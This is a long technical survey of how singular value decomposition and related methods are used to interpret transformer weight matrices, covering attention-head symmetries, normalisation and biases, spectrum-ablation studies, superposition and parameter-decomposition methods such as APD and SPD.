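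A head like GPT-2's has no further freedom of this kind. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem about when two sets of weights make an attention layer compute the same function. Apart from exceptional cases, such as two heads with the same QK matrix, this happens only if the sets differ at most in the order of the heads and in invertible matrices like A, one for each head's OV pair and one for its QK pair. Adding position information to the input, as GPT-2 does, doesn't change this result.

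TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* uses this freedom in an experimental option that replaces a head's factors with ones built from the SVD of their product. In the column convention, W_O becomes U, whose columns are the write directions, and each row of W_V becomes a read direction multiplied by its singular value. For the QK matrix, the query and key factors each get the square roots of the singular values, because there is no obvious reason to treat the two sides differently.

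Rotary position embeddings leave much less freedom in choosing W_Q and W_K. The score contains W_Q^T R W_K, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the tokens. Replacing W_K with A W_K and W_Q with (A^(−1))^T W_Q gives W_Q^T A^(−1) R A W_K. This equals the original at every distance only if A commutes with every rotation (AR = RA). R rotates the 64 query and key coordinates in 32 pairs, each at its own speed, so A can only rotate and rescale within each pair. Tran and colleagues prove that no other changes work. The number of free values in A drops from 4,096 to 64 for QK but stays at 4,096 for OV, which the rotation doesn't affect.

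Grouped-query attention restricts A in a different way. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, four query heads share each key matrix and each value matrix. Any change to a shared key matrix affects all four heads, so they must share one A, whereas separate heads could each have their own. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) describes this as tying heads together so that they can't be transformed independently. *GaugeQuant* (2026) applies the same constraint to shared value matrices.

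In a rotary model, the rows of W_Q and W_K therefore have more meaning than in GPT-2. A single row is still arbitrary, but each pair of rows has a fixed rotation speed. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, used this structure to measure how much a head's scores can depend on distance:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖M_Δ − M_0‖_F² / ‖M_0‖_F².

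M_Δ is the QK matrix for distance Δ, and ‖·‖_F² is the sum of squared entries. The average covers the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the length of the longest text the model can process. ρ is the same for every permitted choice of A.

Induction heads had unusually low values of ρ in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The ten strongest were among the lowest 7% of heads in one model and the lowest 30% in another, and the other two models fell in between. The rank correlation between ρ and a head's induction score ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. This is consistent with induction heads matching content wherever it occurred. Many other heads also have low values, so ρ can narrow the search for induction heads but can't identify them.

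### Scale, centring and biases

An SVD depends on lengths and right angles. Rotating the residual stream preserves both, so the singular vectors rotate with it, but stretching the stream can change both. In a model without normalisation, one could multiply the first coordinate of everything written to the stream by ten and divide every weight that reads this coordinate by ten. The model would behave as before, but its singular vectors would be different. The token-to-token table W_U W_O W_V W_E would stay the same, and so would its eigenvalues and copying score.

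Normalisation rules out most such stretches because it divides by the length of the stream vector. But it also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain before a layer reads it. An analyst can decompose a weight matrix M alone or fold in the gains first and decompose MD, where D is the diagonal matrix of gains, and both options describe the same model.

Suppose M has rows (2, 2) and (1, −1). The first term of its SVD reads along (1, 1) and writes along (1, 0). Folding input gains of 3 and 1 into M gives a matrix with rows (6, 2) and (3, −1). The first read direction turns by 33 degrees, and the first write direction turns by 23 degrees even though the gains apply only to the input. Both turn because the first term depends on which input direction the matrix stretches most, and the gains change that direction.

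Folded read directions apply to vectors before the gain, and unfolded ones apply to vectors after it. Earlier layers write before the gain, so the folded directions are better for comparing what a head reads with what those layers wrote. *further comments*, a set of notes for TransformerLens, argues that it never makes sense to treat the gain and the next matrix as separate objects. Gentile and colleagues also folded the normalisation into CLIP's weights before decomposing them.

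GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the average coordinate, which removes any component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). The model normalises the stream before every layer and before the unembedding, so nothing in the model uses this component. A head may still write along it, and in principle the component could dominate the head's first write direction. Centring all the weights that write to the stream removes the component without changing the model's output. Llama's normalisation doesn't subtract the average, so the component can matter there and an analyst should leave it in.

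Software may make all of these changes without the user noticing. TransformerLens used to fold and centre weights by default when loading a model. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, introduced a new loader that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the changes, and version 4.0 removed the old loader in September. A study that reports singular vectors from this library therefore needs to state the version and settings.

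#### Adding biases

A head's value bias b_V adds the same vector, W_O b_V, to its output whatever the head attends to, because the attention proportions add up to one. TransformerLens moves this vector into a single bias for the whole attention layer, which leaves the OV matrix unchanged. Ahmad and colleagues instead append a 1 to the input and decompose an enlarged matrix that includes the bias.

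Including the bias as an extra column can change the matrix's singular directions considerably. For example, the first term of a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 writes to the first coordinate, with a singular value of 2. Adding a bias of (0, 3) gives an enlarged matrix with rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 3). Its first term writes to the second coordinate, with a singular value of about 3.2, and mostly reads the constant input.

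The choice of 1 is arbitrary. Appending 10 and dividing the bias by 10 gives the same output, but the second row becomes (0, 1, 0.3) and the original order returns. A leading direction in such a decomposition may therefore reflect how someone chose to represent the bias, which can be checked by measuring how much of the read direction lies along the appended coordinate.

For QK matrices, part of the enlarged matrix has no effect at all. With biases, it has the block form

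(W_Q^T W_K  W_Q^T b_K)
(b_Q^T W_K  b_Q^T b_K).

The two terms in the right-hand column shift every key's score equally, so they cancel in the softmax. Setting this column to zero leaves the attention unchanged but generally changes the singular vectors.

Such shifts can also arise without biases. If all the tokens a head can attend to have the same dot product with some vector m, then adding a m^T to the QK matrix, for any vector a, raises or lowers all their scores equally. The matrix could then have a term with a large singular value that has no influence on attention. Bento acknowledges that this also affects ρ. Bento expects weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, to keep such terms small, but did not measure them. Relative attention avoids the problem for individual inputs.

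### Comparing subspaces

A head's 64 write directions span the same subspace however one chooses A, and however the individual vectors turn within it. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compares heads through these subspaces. If the columns of U and U' are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces, the projection kernel is

PK = ‖U^T U'‖_F² = Σ_i cos² θ_i.

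The θ_i are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen in their subspace. For two 64-dimensional subspaces, the kernel is 64 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, it averages 64²/768, or about 5.3.

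In the example with 10 and 9.9, each vector turned by 32 degrees, but together they still span the same plane. The projection kernel for that plane is 2, the highest possible value.

The paper used the projection kernel to estimate which heads in GPT-2 small pass information to which later heads, and compared it with the composition score of Elhage and colleagues. The composition score divides the size of the product of two heads' matrices by their separate sizes, so directions with large singular values count more. For each measure, the paper listed the 20 strongest connections to queries, to keys and to values, then repeated this after folding the gains and centring the weights, which left the model's output unchanged. Of the 60 connections, 57 remained under the projection kernel but only 16 under the composition score, so most of the composition score's strongest connections depended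 on how the weights were stored.

The kernel was also better than the composition score at picking out heads with known roles in indirect object identification. On a measure combining precision and recall, averaged over the three kinds of connection, the kernel scored 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. Random guessing would score around 0.25, because 36 of the 144 heads counted as correct. For connections to values, though, three other similarity measures did better than the kernel.

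Although robust, the kernel gives a direction with a singular value of 0.6 the same weight as one with a singular value of 10. It also shows only that two heads share part of the stream, not what information passes between them. The choice of scale can still affect the kernel, because folding in the gains can tilt a subspace, though the effect was minor in GPT-2 small.

The same idea works for part of a head when several neighbouring singular values are close, because an analyst can treat their directions as one block. The theorem of Yu and colleagues also covers blocks, and only the gaps between the block and the remaining values matter. Publishing the singular values next to the token lists would let readers see which directions to group.

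A simple stability test is to add a little random noise to the weights, repeat the SVD and see which directions stay nearly the same. Retraining the model from a different random start is a stricter test. An analyst then has to compare the vectors through token scores, as Dar and colleagues did with BERT models, or through pixels in image networks such as those of Pearce and colleagues.

### Choosing directions within a subspace

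An extra criterion can single out particular directions within a block. Varimax, which psychologists have long used to make the results of factor analysis easier to interpret, looks for the rotation that makes a table of numbers nearly sparse. *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2020) uses it for this purpose. To apply it to write directions, let y_ij be the score of token i along direction j. Varimax then maximises

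Σ_j (variance over i of y_ij²),

which favours directions with a few large scores and many small ones.

Suppose a block has two directions and only two tokens matter, "fire" and "law". If each direction mixes the two equally, every squared score is ½ and the variance is zero. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees gives one for "fire" and one for "law". The squared scores are then 1 and 0, with a variance of ¼. Varimax maximises this variance, so it selects the rotated directions. Applying varimax to the stream's original coordinates would not help, because it would rotate the directions towards coordinates that have no meaning.

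If the singular values in the block are equal, rotating the read and write directions together gives another valid SVD. If they differ, we can still rotate the write directions and keep the matrix exact by writing it as (UR)(R^T Σ V^T), where R is the rotation and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal. The rotated write directions are still perpendicular, but the new read vectors generally aren't, so an input along one read vector can activate several terms. In an SVD, it would activate only one.

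*Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) notes that varimax leaves the fit to the data unchanged, and that experts in several fields have found the resulting variables easier to recognise. That benefit may not carry over to attention heads. Like the kurtosis criterion in ROTATE, varimax favours directions that strongly affect only a few tokens, so it may make even a random subspace look more readable. Applying varimax to random subspaces of the same size would show how much of the improvement comes from the head.

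## Does a large singular value mark an important direction?

An SVD sorts its terms by singular value, and most analysts read the top of the list first. But a singular value measures only how much a matrix would amplify an input along v_i, not how much of v_i its inputs contain. On an input x, term i writes σ_i (v_i · x) u_i, so the average squared size of what it writes is

σ_i² × mean of (v_i · x)².

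The write directions are perpendicular, so these amounts add up to the average squared length of the whole output. For example, a term with a singular value of 10 and an average (v_i · x)² of 0.01 contributes 10² × 0.01 = 1. Another term with a singular value of 2 and an average (v_i · x)² of 4 contributes 2² × 4 = 16, which is 16 times as much despite its smaller singular value.

Size isn't the same as importance either, since later layers may ignore a large output or depend on a small one.

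### Comparing trained matrices with random ones

A matrix of random numbers also has large and small singular values, so an analyst needs to know what spread to expect without any learning. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes it. If a large m-by-n matrix, with m no greater than n, has independent random entries with mean 0 and standard deviation s, nearly all its singular values lie between

s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m).

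For a matrix with the shape of GPT-2 small's W_in, the limits are 27.7s and 83.1s, so the largest singular value is about three times the smallest before training. For a square matrix, the lower limit is zero.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, used this law as a baseline for BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. Query, key and value matrices had singular values well above the random range. Many MLP matrices had singular values both above and below that range. The attention output matrices mostly stayed close to random.

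The lower limit is somewhat uncertain, because Staats and colleagues estimated s from the trained weights. A few large learned singular values raise this estimate, and therefore the lower limit, so some unlearned values could fall below the range.

The activations provide better evidence. Staats and colleagues compared each read direction of a matrix with the closest principal direction of the matrix's inputs. Principal directions are perpendicular directions that describe how the inputs vary around their mean. In one BERT layer's W_in, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values and was much lower in between. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, it would be about 0.12.

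This shows that training has shaped the directions with the smallest singular values. The inputs may still contain little of those directions, because the comparison includes principal directions along which the inputs barely vary.

In a middle layer of Pythia, directions with large singular values began to match the data within the first 1,000 training updates, while those with the smallest values did so only late in training.

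### Removing parts of the spectrum

To test importance directly, Staats and colleagues ranked each matrix's singular values from largest to smallest and split them into ten equal groups. They set one group to zero in every Pythia matrix of a given type and measured the rise in perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

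Removing the largest tenth of the singular values did serious damage in every type of matrix. For query, key and value matrices, the damage then shrank steadily as the removed values got smaller. For the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle.

Their explanation depends on the shape of the matrix. In a non-square random matrix, every singular value starts well above zero, so training can decrease it as well as increase it. A small singular value may therefore be a result of training. In a square matrix, many singular values start near zero, and most of those stay negligible.

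Fine-tuning seems to make the small singular values more important. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions about short passages. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning had little effect on the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards caused a sharp drop. This comparison isn't quite fair, because a model that loses directions before fine-tuning can learn to do without them. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth could be the third most influential group after fine-tuning.

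Even singular values inside the random range can matter. In another experiment, Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. They then removed singular values amounting to 80% of the total from those two layers. The normal network's accuracy fell only from 53.5% to about 50%, but the frozen network's fell from 46% to the level of random guessing, because its later layers had learned to use the specific random weights in the frozen layers. Agreement with the Marchenko–Pastur law is therefore evidence that a matrix contains little learned information, but the model may still need that matrix.

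### Attention scores and blocks of columns

In the Pythia-160M heads that Franco and colleagues studied, the largest contributions to relative attention often came from the smallest singular values, but in their toy model the most important pair of features had the largest singular value. The toy model drew the strengths of all its features from the same range, so their relative importance depended on the singular values. In a language model, feature strengths vary much more in the vectors that reach a head.

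Manvi and Tajreen (August 2026) measured how much of the output of Gemma-2-2B's matrices lies along their leading write directions. They compared directions from an ordinary SVD of the whole matrix with directions from tiled SVD, which cuts the matrix into blocks of columns, usually 512 wide, and takes the top two directions of each block. The table shows the average share of the output's squared length, or energy, along each direction, in percentage points above the share along a random direction.

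| Layer | MLP output, whole | MLP output, blocks | Attention output, whole | Attention output, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 12.6 | 8.0 | 19.2 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 10.7 | 9.7 | 34.6 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 20.2 |
| 18 | 1.6 | 17.2 | 10.2 | 38.3 |
| 25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 14.6 |

Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single SVD summarises the matrix poorly. However, their score puts the whole-matrix SVD at a disadvantage. With the default settings, an MLP output matrix has 18 blocks and so 36 directions. The shares of 36 perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 100%, so their average can't exceed 2.8%. An average of 1.6% means the 36 directions together account for more than half of the energy.

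Directions from different blocks don't have to be perpendicular, so their shares can count the same energy more than once. In layer 18, the shares add up to about 600%, so many of the directions must be similar. A fairer test would compare how much energy each set of directions captures as a whole. Manvi and Tajreen measured this for the block directions, but compared them only with random ones. Taking more than two directions per block added little, which also suggests that the directions overlap.

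The study also set a low bar for agreement between a direction's token scores and its measured effect on the output. A layer could pass with a correlation of 0.05, and the first six layers were exempt, though the correlation reached about 0.91 in the last MLP. All the results come from one model and 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. Both researchers work at Aquin Labs, and they designed the method and the criteria, which all 182 matrices passed.

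### When the leading directions are enough

In some models, the directions with the largest singular values do contain nearly everything that matters. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97. Such a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones, which is known as grokking. Once the network had grokked, they replaced one matrix at a time with a version that kept only a few directions. The table gives the resulting accuracy on new examples, in percent.

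| Matrix | Directions kept, on average | Strongest | Weakest | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | 7.7 of 97 | 99.74 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| W_in | 13.0 of 128 | 99.80 | 5.50 | 12.49 |
| W_out | 8.7 of 128 | 99.95 | 5.50 | 8.00 |
| W_U | 8.8 of 98 | 99.86 | 1.07 | 6.02 |

The strongest directions score high partly by design, because Mehendale and Chopra kept the smallest number of them that preserved 99% of the accuracy. The informative results are that so few directions were enough and that the same number of weak or random directions was nearly useless.

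The number is about eight because, for this task, the network represents each input by waves of about four frequencies, and each frequency needs two directions, one for a sine and one for a cosine.

Strong weight decay probably explains why these directions have the largest singular values. It shrank every weight by 0.1% per step, so by step 4,000 the random starting values had shrunk to 2% of their original size. Only directions that training kept reinforcing could stay large. Language models usually train with much weaker weight decay and have far more to learn, so their singular values are likely to be a less reliable guide to which directions are important.

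Mehendale and Chopra also warn against judging such tests by accuracy alone. At one stage of training a simpler network without attention, 65 of 128 directions were enough to preserve its accuracy, but 122 were needed to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values. The outputs could change a lot without causing a mistake because the correct answer had a large lead over the others.

#### Better answers from a smaller matrix

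Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that removing small singular values can improve a language model. Their method, LASER, replaces one matrix with its closest low-rank approximation. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, reducing the rank of one late MLP matrix raised accuracy on CounterFact, a set of factual questions, from 13.3% to 24.1%. The gains came mostly on facts that were rare in the training data.

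This was an unusually large improvement. On the same questions, Llama 2-7B went from 35.6% to 37.6%, and GPT-J didn't improve on another question set, HotPotQA. The researchers searched for the best layer and rank for each model and task using a fifth of the questions, then tested on the rest. Reducing the rank of early MLP layers generally hurt performance.

When Sharma and colleagues kept only the terms they had previously removed, the model answered with common words such as "of", or with a wrong answer of the right kind. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) attributes the common words to simple associations, such as which word usually follows "in". These associations can hide a factual answer, but they help predict ordinary text. Removing the terms therefore raised GPT-J's perplexity on its training data slightly, from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0.

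*Shortcuts in the Tail*, presented at ICML 2026, reports a similar pattern for the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. Keeping only the top singular directions of these changes lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points across three models and four tasks. It also made the models rely less on shortcuts, which are misleading cues that happen to go with the right answer in the training data. This is consistent with the BERT results, because the top singular direction of a change can lie along a direction that has a small singular value in the full matrix.

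The leading direction can also have a specific function. A few tokens in language models have exceptionally long residual stream vectors. Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, approximated the layers that produce these vectors by matrices and found that the matrices' leading read direction triggers the long vectors.

### Weighting the SVD by the activations

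If the problem is that an SVD ignores the inputs, one remedy is to include them. Let C be the average of x x^T over a sample of inputs, and let S be a matrix with S S^T = C. Instead of M, one decomposes M S:

M S = Σ_i τ_i a_i b_i^T, so M = Σ_i τ_i a_i c_i^T, where c_i = (S^(−1))^T b_i.

On the sample, (c_i · x)² averages 1 for each new read vector c_i, and the readings of different terms are uncorrelated. Term i therefore contributes τ_i² to the average squared output, and dropping the terms with the smallest τ_i gives the smallest possible output error for the rank that remains. If the two readings in the example at the start of the section are uncorrelated, the singular values 10 and 2 become 1 and 4, which reverses their order.

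Researchers developed this method to compress models. *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used it to remove 20% of the parameters of LLaMA-7B. Each remaining term needs two stored vectors, so cutting a square matrix's parameters by 20% means dropping about 60% of its terms. The table shows the perplexity on three collections of text.

| Text | Original | Ordinary SVD | Weighted SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
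| WikiText-2 | 5.68 | 20,061 | 7.94 |
| Penn Treebank | 8.35 | 20,306 | 16.22 |
| C4 | 7.34 | 18,800 | 15.84 |

Ordinary SVD truncation destroyed the model's performance even though it removed only the smallest singular values. LASER avoided such damage by reducing one carefully chosen matrix, whereas this truncation cut matrices throughout the model. The same treatment did much less damage to larger models, and LLaMA-65B still had a perplexity of 11.27 on WikiText-2 afterward.

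The simpler correction of rescaling each input coordinate by its average size doesn't fully solve the problem, because it ignores correlations between coordinates. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, dropping a singular value of 0.1 after this correction caused an error of 1.1, while dropping one of 0.9 caused an error of 0.7.

#### What the weighting gives up

The weighted SVD depends on the sample as well as the weights. Its write directions a_i are the eigenvectors of M C M^T, which is the average of (M x)(M x)^T. They are the principal directions of the matrix's outputs on the sample, so one could find them by recording those outputs without looking at the weights.

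The results also depend on the sample. Perplexity rose by 40% on WikiText-2, from which Wang and colleagues took their sample, and roughly doubled on the other two collections. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) points out that such methods normally use one fixed sample and apply the same approximation to every input. A direction that matters only for rare inputs will have a small τ_i if the sample contains few such inputs.

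The read vectors also stop being perpendicular, as *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) notes. For example, let M be diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and let the two input coordinates each have a mean square of 1 and their product an average of 0.5. The ordinary read directions are the coordinate axes, but the weighted ones are only about 67 degrees apart, so an input along one also activates the other term. This makes it harder to describe each term as a separate detector, though features in superposition aren't perpendicular either.

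Even a weighted singular value measures only the size of an output. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) argues that this error doesn't directly capture the effect on the model's loss, and estimates how much each singular value contributes to the loss instead. Such estimates can use gradients. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, a small increase in σ_i changes the loss at the rate

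(v_i · x)(u_i · g),

added up over all the positions where the matrix acts. *Compress to Impress* (2025) uses gradients of the singular values from about 100 examples to choose which matrices to reduce, replacing LASER's search through the layers. The first factor depends on the inputs and the second on everything the model does after the matrix, so neither can come from an SVD of the matrix alone.

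## What happens when a matrix handles more features than its rank?

A network can store more features than it has dimensions because only a few of them are present at a time. In the toy model of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, a matrix W compresses a list x of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the model rebuilds the list as

x̂ = ReLU(W^T W x + b).

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. With five features and two dimensions, the columns can form a regular pentagon. Suppose the columns have length 1 and only one feature is present, with strength 1. Its vector then has dot products of 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81 with the five columns. The correct output is a 1 and four zeros, so the last four numbers are interference. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and a bias of −0.31 cancels the two 0.31s. The bias also reduces the 1 to 0.69, but longer columns and a more negative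 bias can restore it to 1.

The scheme fails when two features whose directions aren't neighbours in the pentagon occur together. Their directions add up to a short vector that points exactly along the feature direction between them. With the same bias, the model then outputs that third feature, at a strength of 0.31, and misses both features that are present. Packing features this tightly helps only if such combinations are rare.

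Interference is harder for an attention head to handle, because the head reads its input with dot products and has no ReLU to remove it. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two sparse features share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but a linear decoder always leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. To recover every combination of k features, a linear map needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as k², while methods designed for sparse signals need a number roughly proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

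### Too few directions, at the wrong angles

The five-feature W has only two rows, so its SVD has at most two terms. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) conclude that an SVD couldn't find the model's five mechanisms even in principle.

Even when the SVD has a term for every feature, its singular vectors can't all match the features unless the features are perpendicular. Suppose a head copies two features, f_1 for lawsuits and f_2 for prisons, whose directions are 60 degrees apart. Its matrix is f_1 f_1^T + f_2 f_2^T, which has rank 2, but its singular vectors point along f_1 + f_2 and f_1 − f_2. The sum responds to law in general, with a singular value of 1.5, and the difference contrasts lawsuits with prisons, with a singular value of 0.5. Both could have readable token lists, although neither is one of the head's two features.

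Both problems occur in a head that copies three features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane:

f_1 = (1, 0), f_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), f_3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the head gives them equal weight, its matrix is

M = f_1 f_1^T + f_2 f_2^T + f_3 f_3^T = 1.5 I,

where I is the identity matrix. Both singular values are 1.5, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane are an equally valid answer, as with every tie. Changing the weights breaks the tie. The table shows the cosine similarities of each singular vector with f_1, f_2 and f_3, in that order.

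| Weights | Singular values | First vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 | arbitrary | arbitrary |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.87, −0.87 |
| 2, 1.5, 1 | 2.68 and 1.82 | 0.97, −0.71, −0.26 | 0.26, 0.71, −0.97 |

When f_1 has twice the weight of the others, the first singular vector is exactly f_1. The second overlaps f_2 and f_3 equally, with opposite signs, so it doesn't match any single feature. If f_2 is fire and f_3 is music, the second vector's token list could have words about fire at the top and words about music at the bottom. An analyst might mistake this for a single contrast that the head draws between fire and music.

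The exact match with f_1 also depends on f_2 and f_3 having equal weights. With weights of 2, 1.5 and 1, the first singular vector is 15 degrees from f_1, and the second is 15 degrees from the line through f_3, the least important feature. Neither vector represents f_2, which lies at 45 degrees to both of their lines. An SVD can therefore recover a dominant feature and blend the rest. A readable list for a direction doesn't show that the direction is a single feature.

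Superposition also distorts connections that an analyst reads directly from the weights. The head with equal weights only copies, so it is not meant to link f_1 to f_2. But f_2^T M f_1 is −0.75, which looks as if the head suppresses f_2 when it reads f_1. This value comes entirely from the angle between the features, and it is half the size of the intended connection, f_1^T M f_1 = 1.5. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 report by Olah and colleagues that found such interference in a one-layer language model. For one feature, interference and intended connections overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Olah and colleagues labelled their report low-confidence.

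### How many features does a head use?

A head may use only a few of the features in the residual stream, and those it uses may become perpendicular to the others, as they did in the toy model of Franco and colleagues. Both limits of the SVD would then matter much less.

Nobody knows how many features a real head uses. In Pythia-160M, a few singular directions were enough to reconstruct relative attention, which suggests roughly how many features matter at once. The total may be larger, because a head may use different features in different sentences.

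Franco and colleagues also tested their toy head with too many features. They gave it five dimensions and between five and ten pairs of features to match, each pair slightly less important than the one before. The most important pairs still lined up with their own singular vectors, while the least important ones all shared the term with the smallest singular value. A head with ten dimensions and up to 20 pairs behaved the same way. With ten pairs and five terms, if only the last term is shared, six pairs share it.

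When two features share a term, the head mistakenly pairs the queries of one with the keys of the other. Suppose one term has to match verbs with their subjects and pronouns with names. Its query side responds to both verbs and pronouns, and its key side to both subjects and names, so the head will also attend from verbs to names.

This result suggests that the leading directions are more reliable than the last ones. However, the experiment is preliminary, and its pairs had a clear order of importance. A matrix that handles many features of similar importance could behave more like the three-feature head with equal weights, where even the leading direction is arbitrary. The toy model's features could also move apart during training, while those in a language model have to suit many heads and MLP layers at once.

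### Allowing more components than the rank

In the discussion of the 2022 GPT-2 study, a reader suggested sparse coding as a way around the rank limit. Applied to weights, sparse coding writes each column of a matrix as a sum of a few directions from a list that can be longer than the rank. It looks for a matrix D, whose columns are these directions, and a table of coefficients A that minimise

‖W − D A‖² + λ Σ |A_ij|.

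The second part favours coefficients of zero, which makes sense only if the columns of W are meaningful units. In W_out each column belongs to a neuron, so sparse coding would look for directions that several neurons share. The columns of an OV matrix are not meaningful units. For example, the simplest sparse coding description of M = 1.5 I uses the two coordinate axes, which do not reveal the three features. One could instead apply sparse coding to W_O W_V W_E, which has one column per token.

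A more basic difficulty is that different sets of features can produce the same matrix. Three features at 120 degrees to each other sum to the matrix 1.5 I, and so do the same three features rotated by any angle, or four directions 45 degrees apart with weights of 0.75. No method can tell these sets apart without information about which inputs occur or what the rest of the network does with the outputs.

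#### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues get this information by running the network. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits all of a network's weights into components, each of which is a full set of weights for every layer. Training adjusts the components to meet three conditions:

1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. A few components are enough for any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, keeps the k largest contributors, and trains them to reproduce the output without the others.
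3. Each component is simple. A penalty on the singular values of the active components favours those that have low rank and involve few layers.

In the toy model of superposition, the correct component for feature c is the rank-one matrix w_c e_c^T, where w_c is column c of W and e_c is a vector with a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. This component reads the strength of feature c and writes it along w_c. There can be as many such components as features, whatever the rank of W. APD found them but made them 7–11% too short, and it was brittle with five features in two dimensions, where interference is strong.

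#### Stochastic parameter decomposition

APD uses a lot of memory because each component takes as much as the whole network. It also requires someone to choose k, and nobody knows the right value in advance for a real model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces the full-size components with subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of single matrices. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank.

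Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) learns to predict a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and requires the network's output to stay the same. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may be removed, halved or kept. A penalty on g pushes as many importances as possible towards zero.

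The table shows how well the two methods recovered the columns of W. "Direction" is the average cosine similarity between each column and its best match, and "length" is the average ratio of their lengths. Perfect recovery gives 1 for both.

| Toy model | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
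| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, extra identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, extra identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

In the last two models, the compressed vector passes through an identity matrix before the network rebuilds the list. In the smaller model, SPD used two of the 20 subcomponents available for this matrix. All five features pass through the matrix, but it acts the same way on every direction, so no part of it is specific to one feature.

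The three-feature head shows why a split by feature would fail the test. For the input f_1, the three terms write f_1, −0.5 f_2 and −0.5 f_3, which add up to 1.5 f_1. Removing only the f_2 term rotates the output by 19 degrees, so that term matters even when f_2 is absent. SPD would probably describe this head, like the identity matrix, as a single two-dimensional component. Parameter decomposition finds the parts of the weights that a network uses separately, and these need not match its features one to one.

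#### A disputed toy model

A harder test used a network with only 50 neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. APD and SPD both split W_in into 100 components, one per input, although its rank is at most 50. APD also split W_out into roughly one component per input, but SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that were all important together, so they amounted to one component of rank 50.

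Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure beforehand which answer to expect. They believe SPD's answer is correct and attribute APD's to a poor choice of k. But SPD also splits W_out into about one piece per input if the penalty on importance is too strong. The output error then rises, which gives some warning, but the settings can still determine the answer.

This network also may not perform computation in superposition. Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution depends less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, so they called it compressed computation instead. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) supports this distinction.

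*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends SPD to small transformers. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) also looks for directions in the space of all weights, but reconstructs the gradients of individual examples rather than the weights.

### Decomposing a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports Goodfire's decomposition of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The paper describes its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), as similar to an SVD that allows more terms than the rank and accounts for how the rest of the network uses each term.

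VPD differs from SPD mainly in two parts of its objective. It uses random multipliers, but it also uses gradients to search for the multipliers that change the output most, and trains the subcomponents to reduce that change. It also penalises subcomponents that are important too often. The researchers had noticed that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, one when their dot product with the input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. This is the same kind of blend as fire and music in the three-feature example.

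The penalty on a subcomponent with total importance F is about F log₂(1 + F). A subcomponent needed 200 times has a penalty of about 1,530, while two needed 100 times each have a combined penalty of about 1,332, so splitting it lowers the total.

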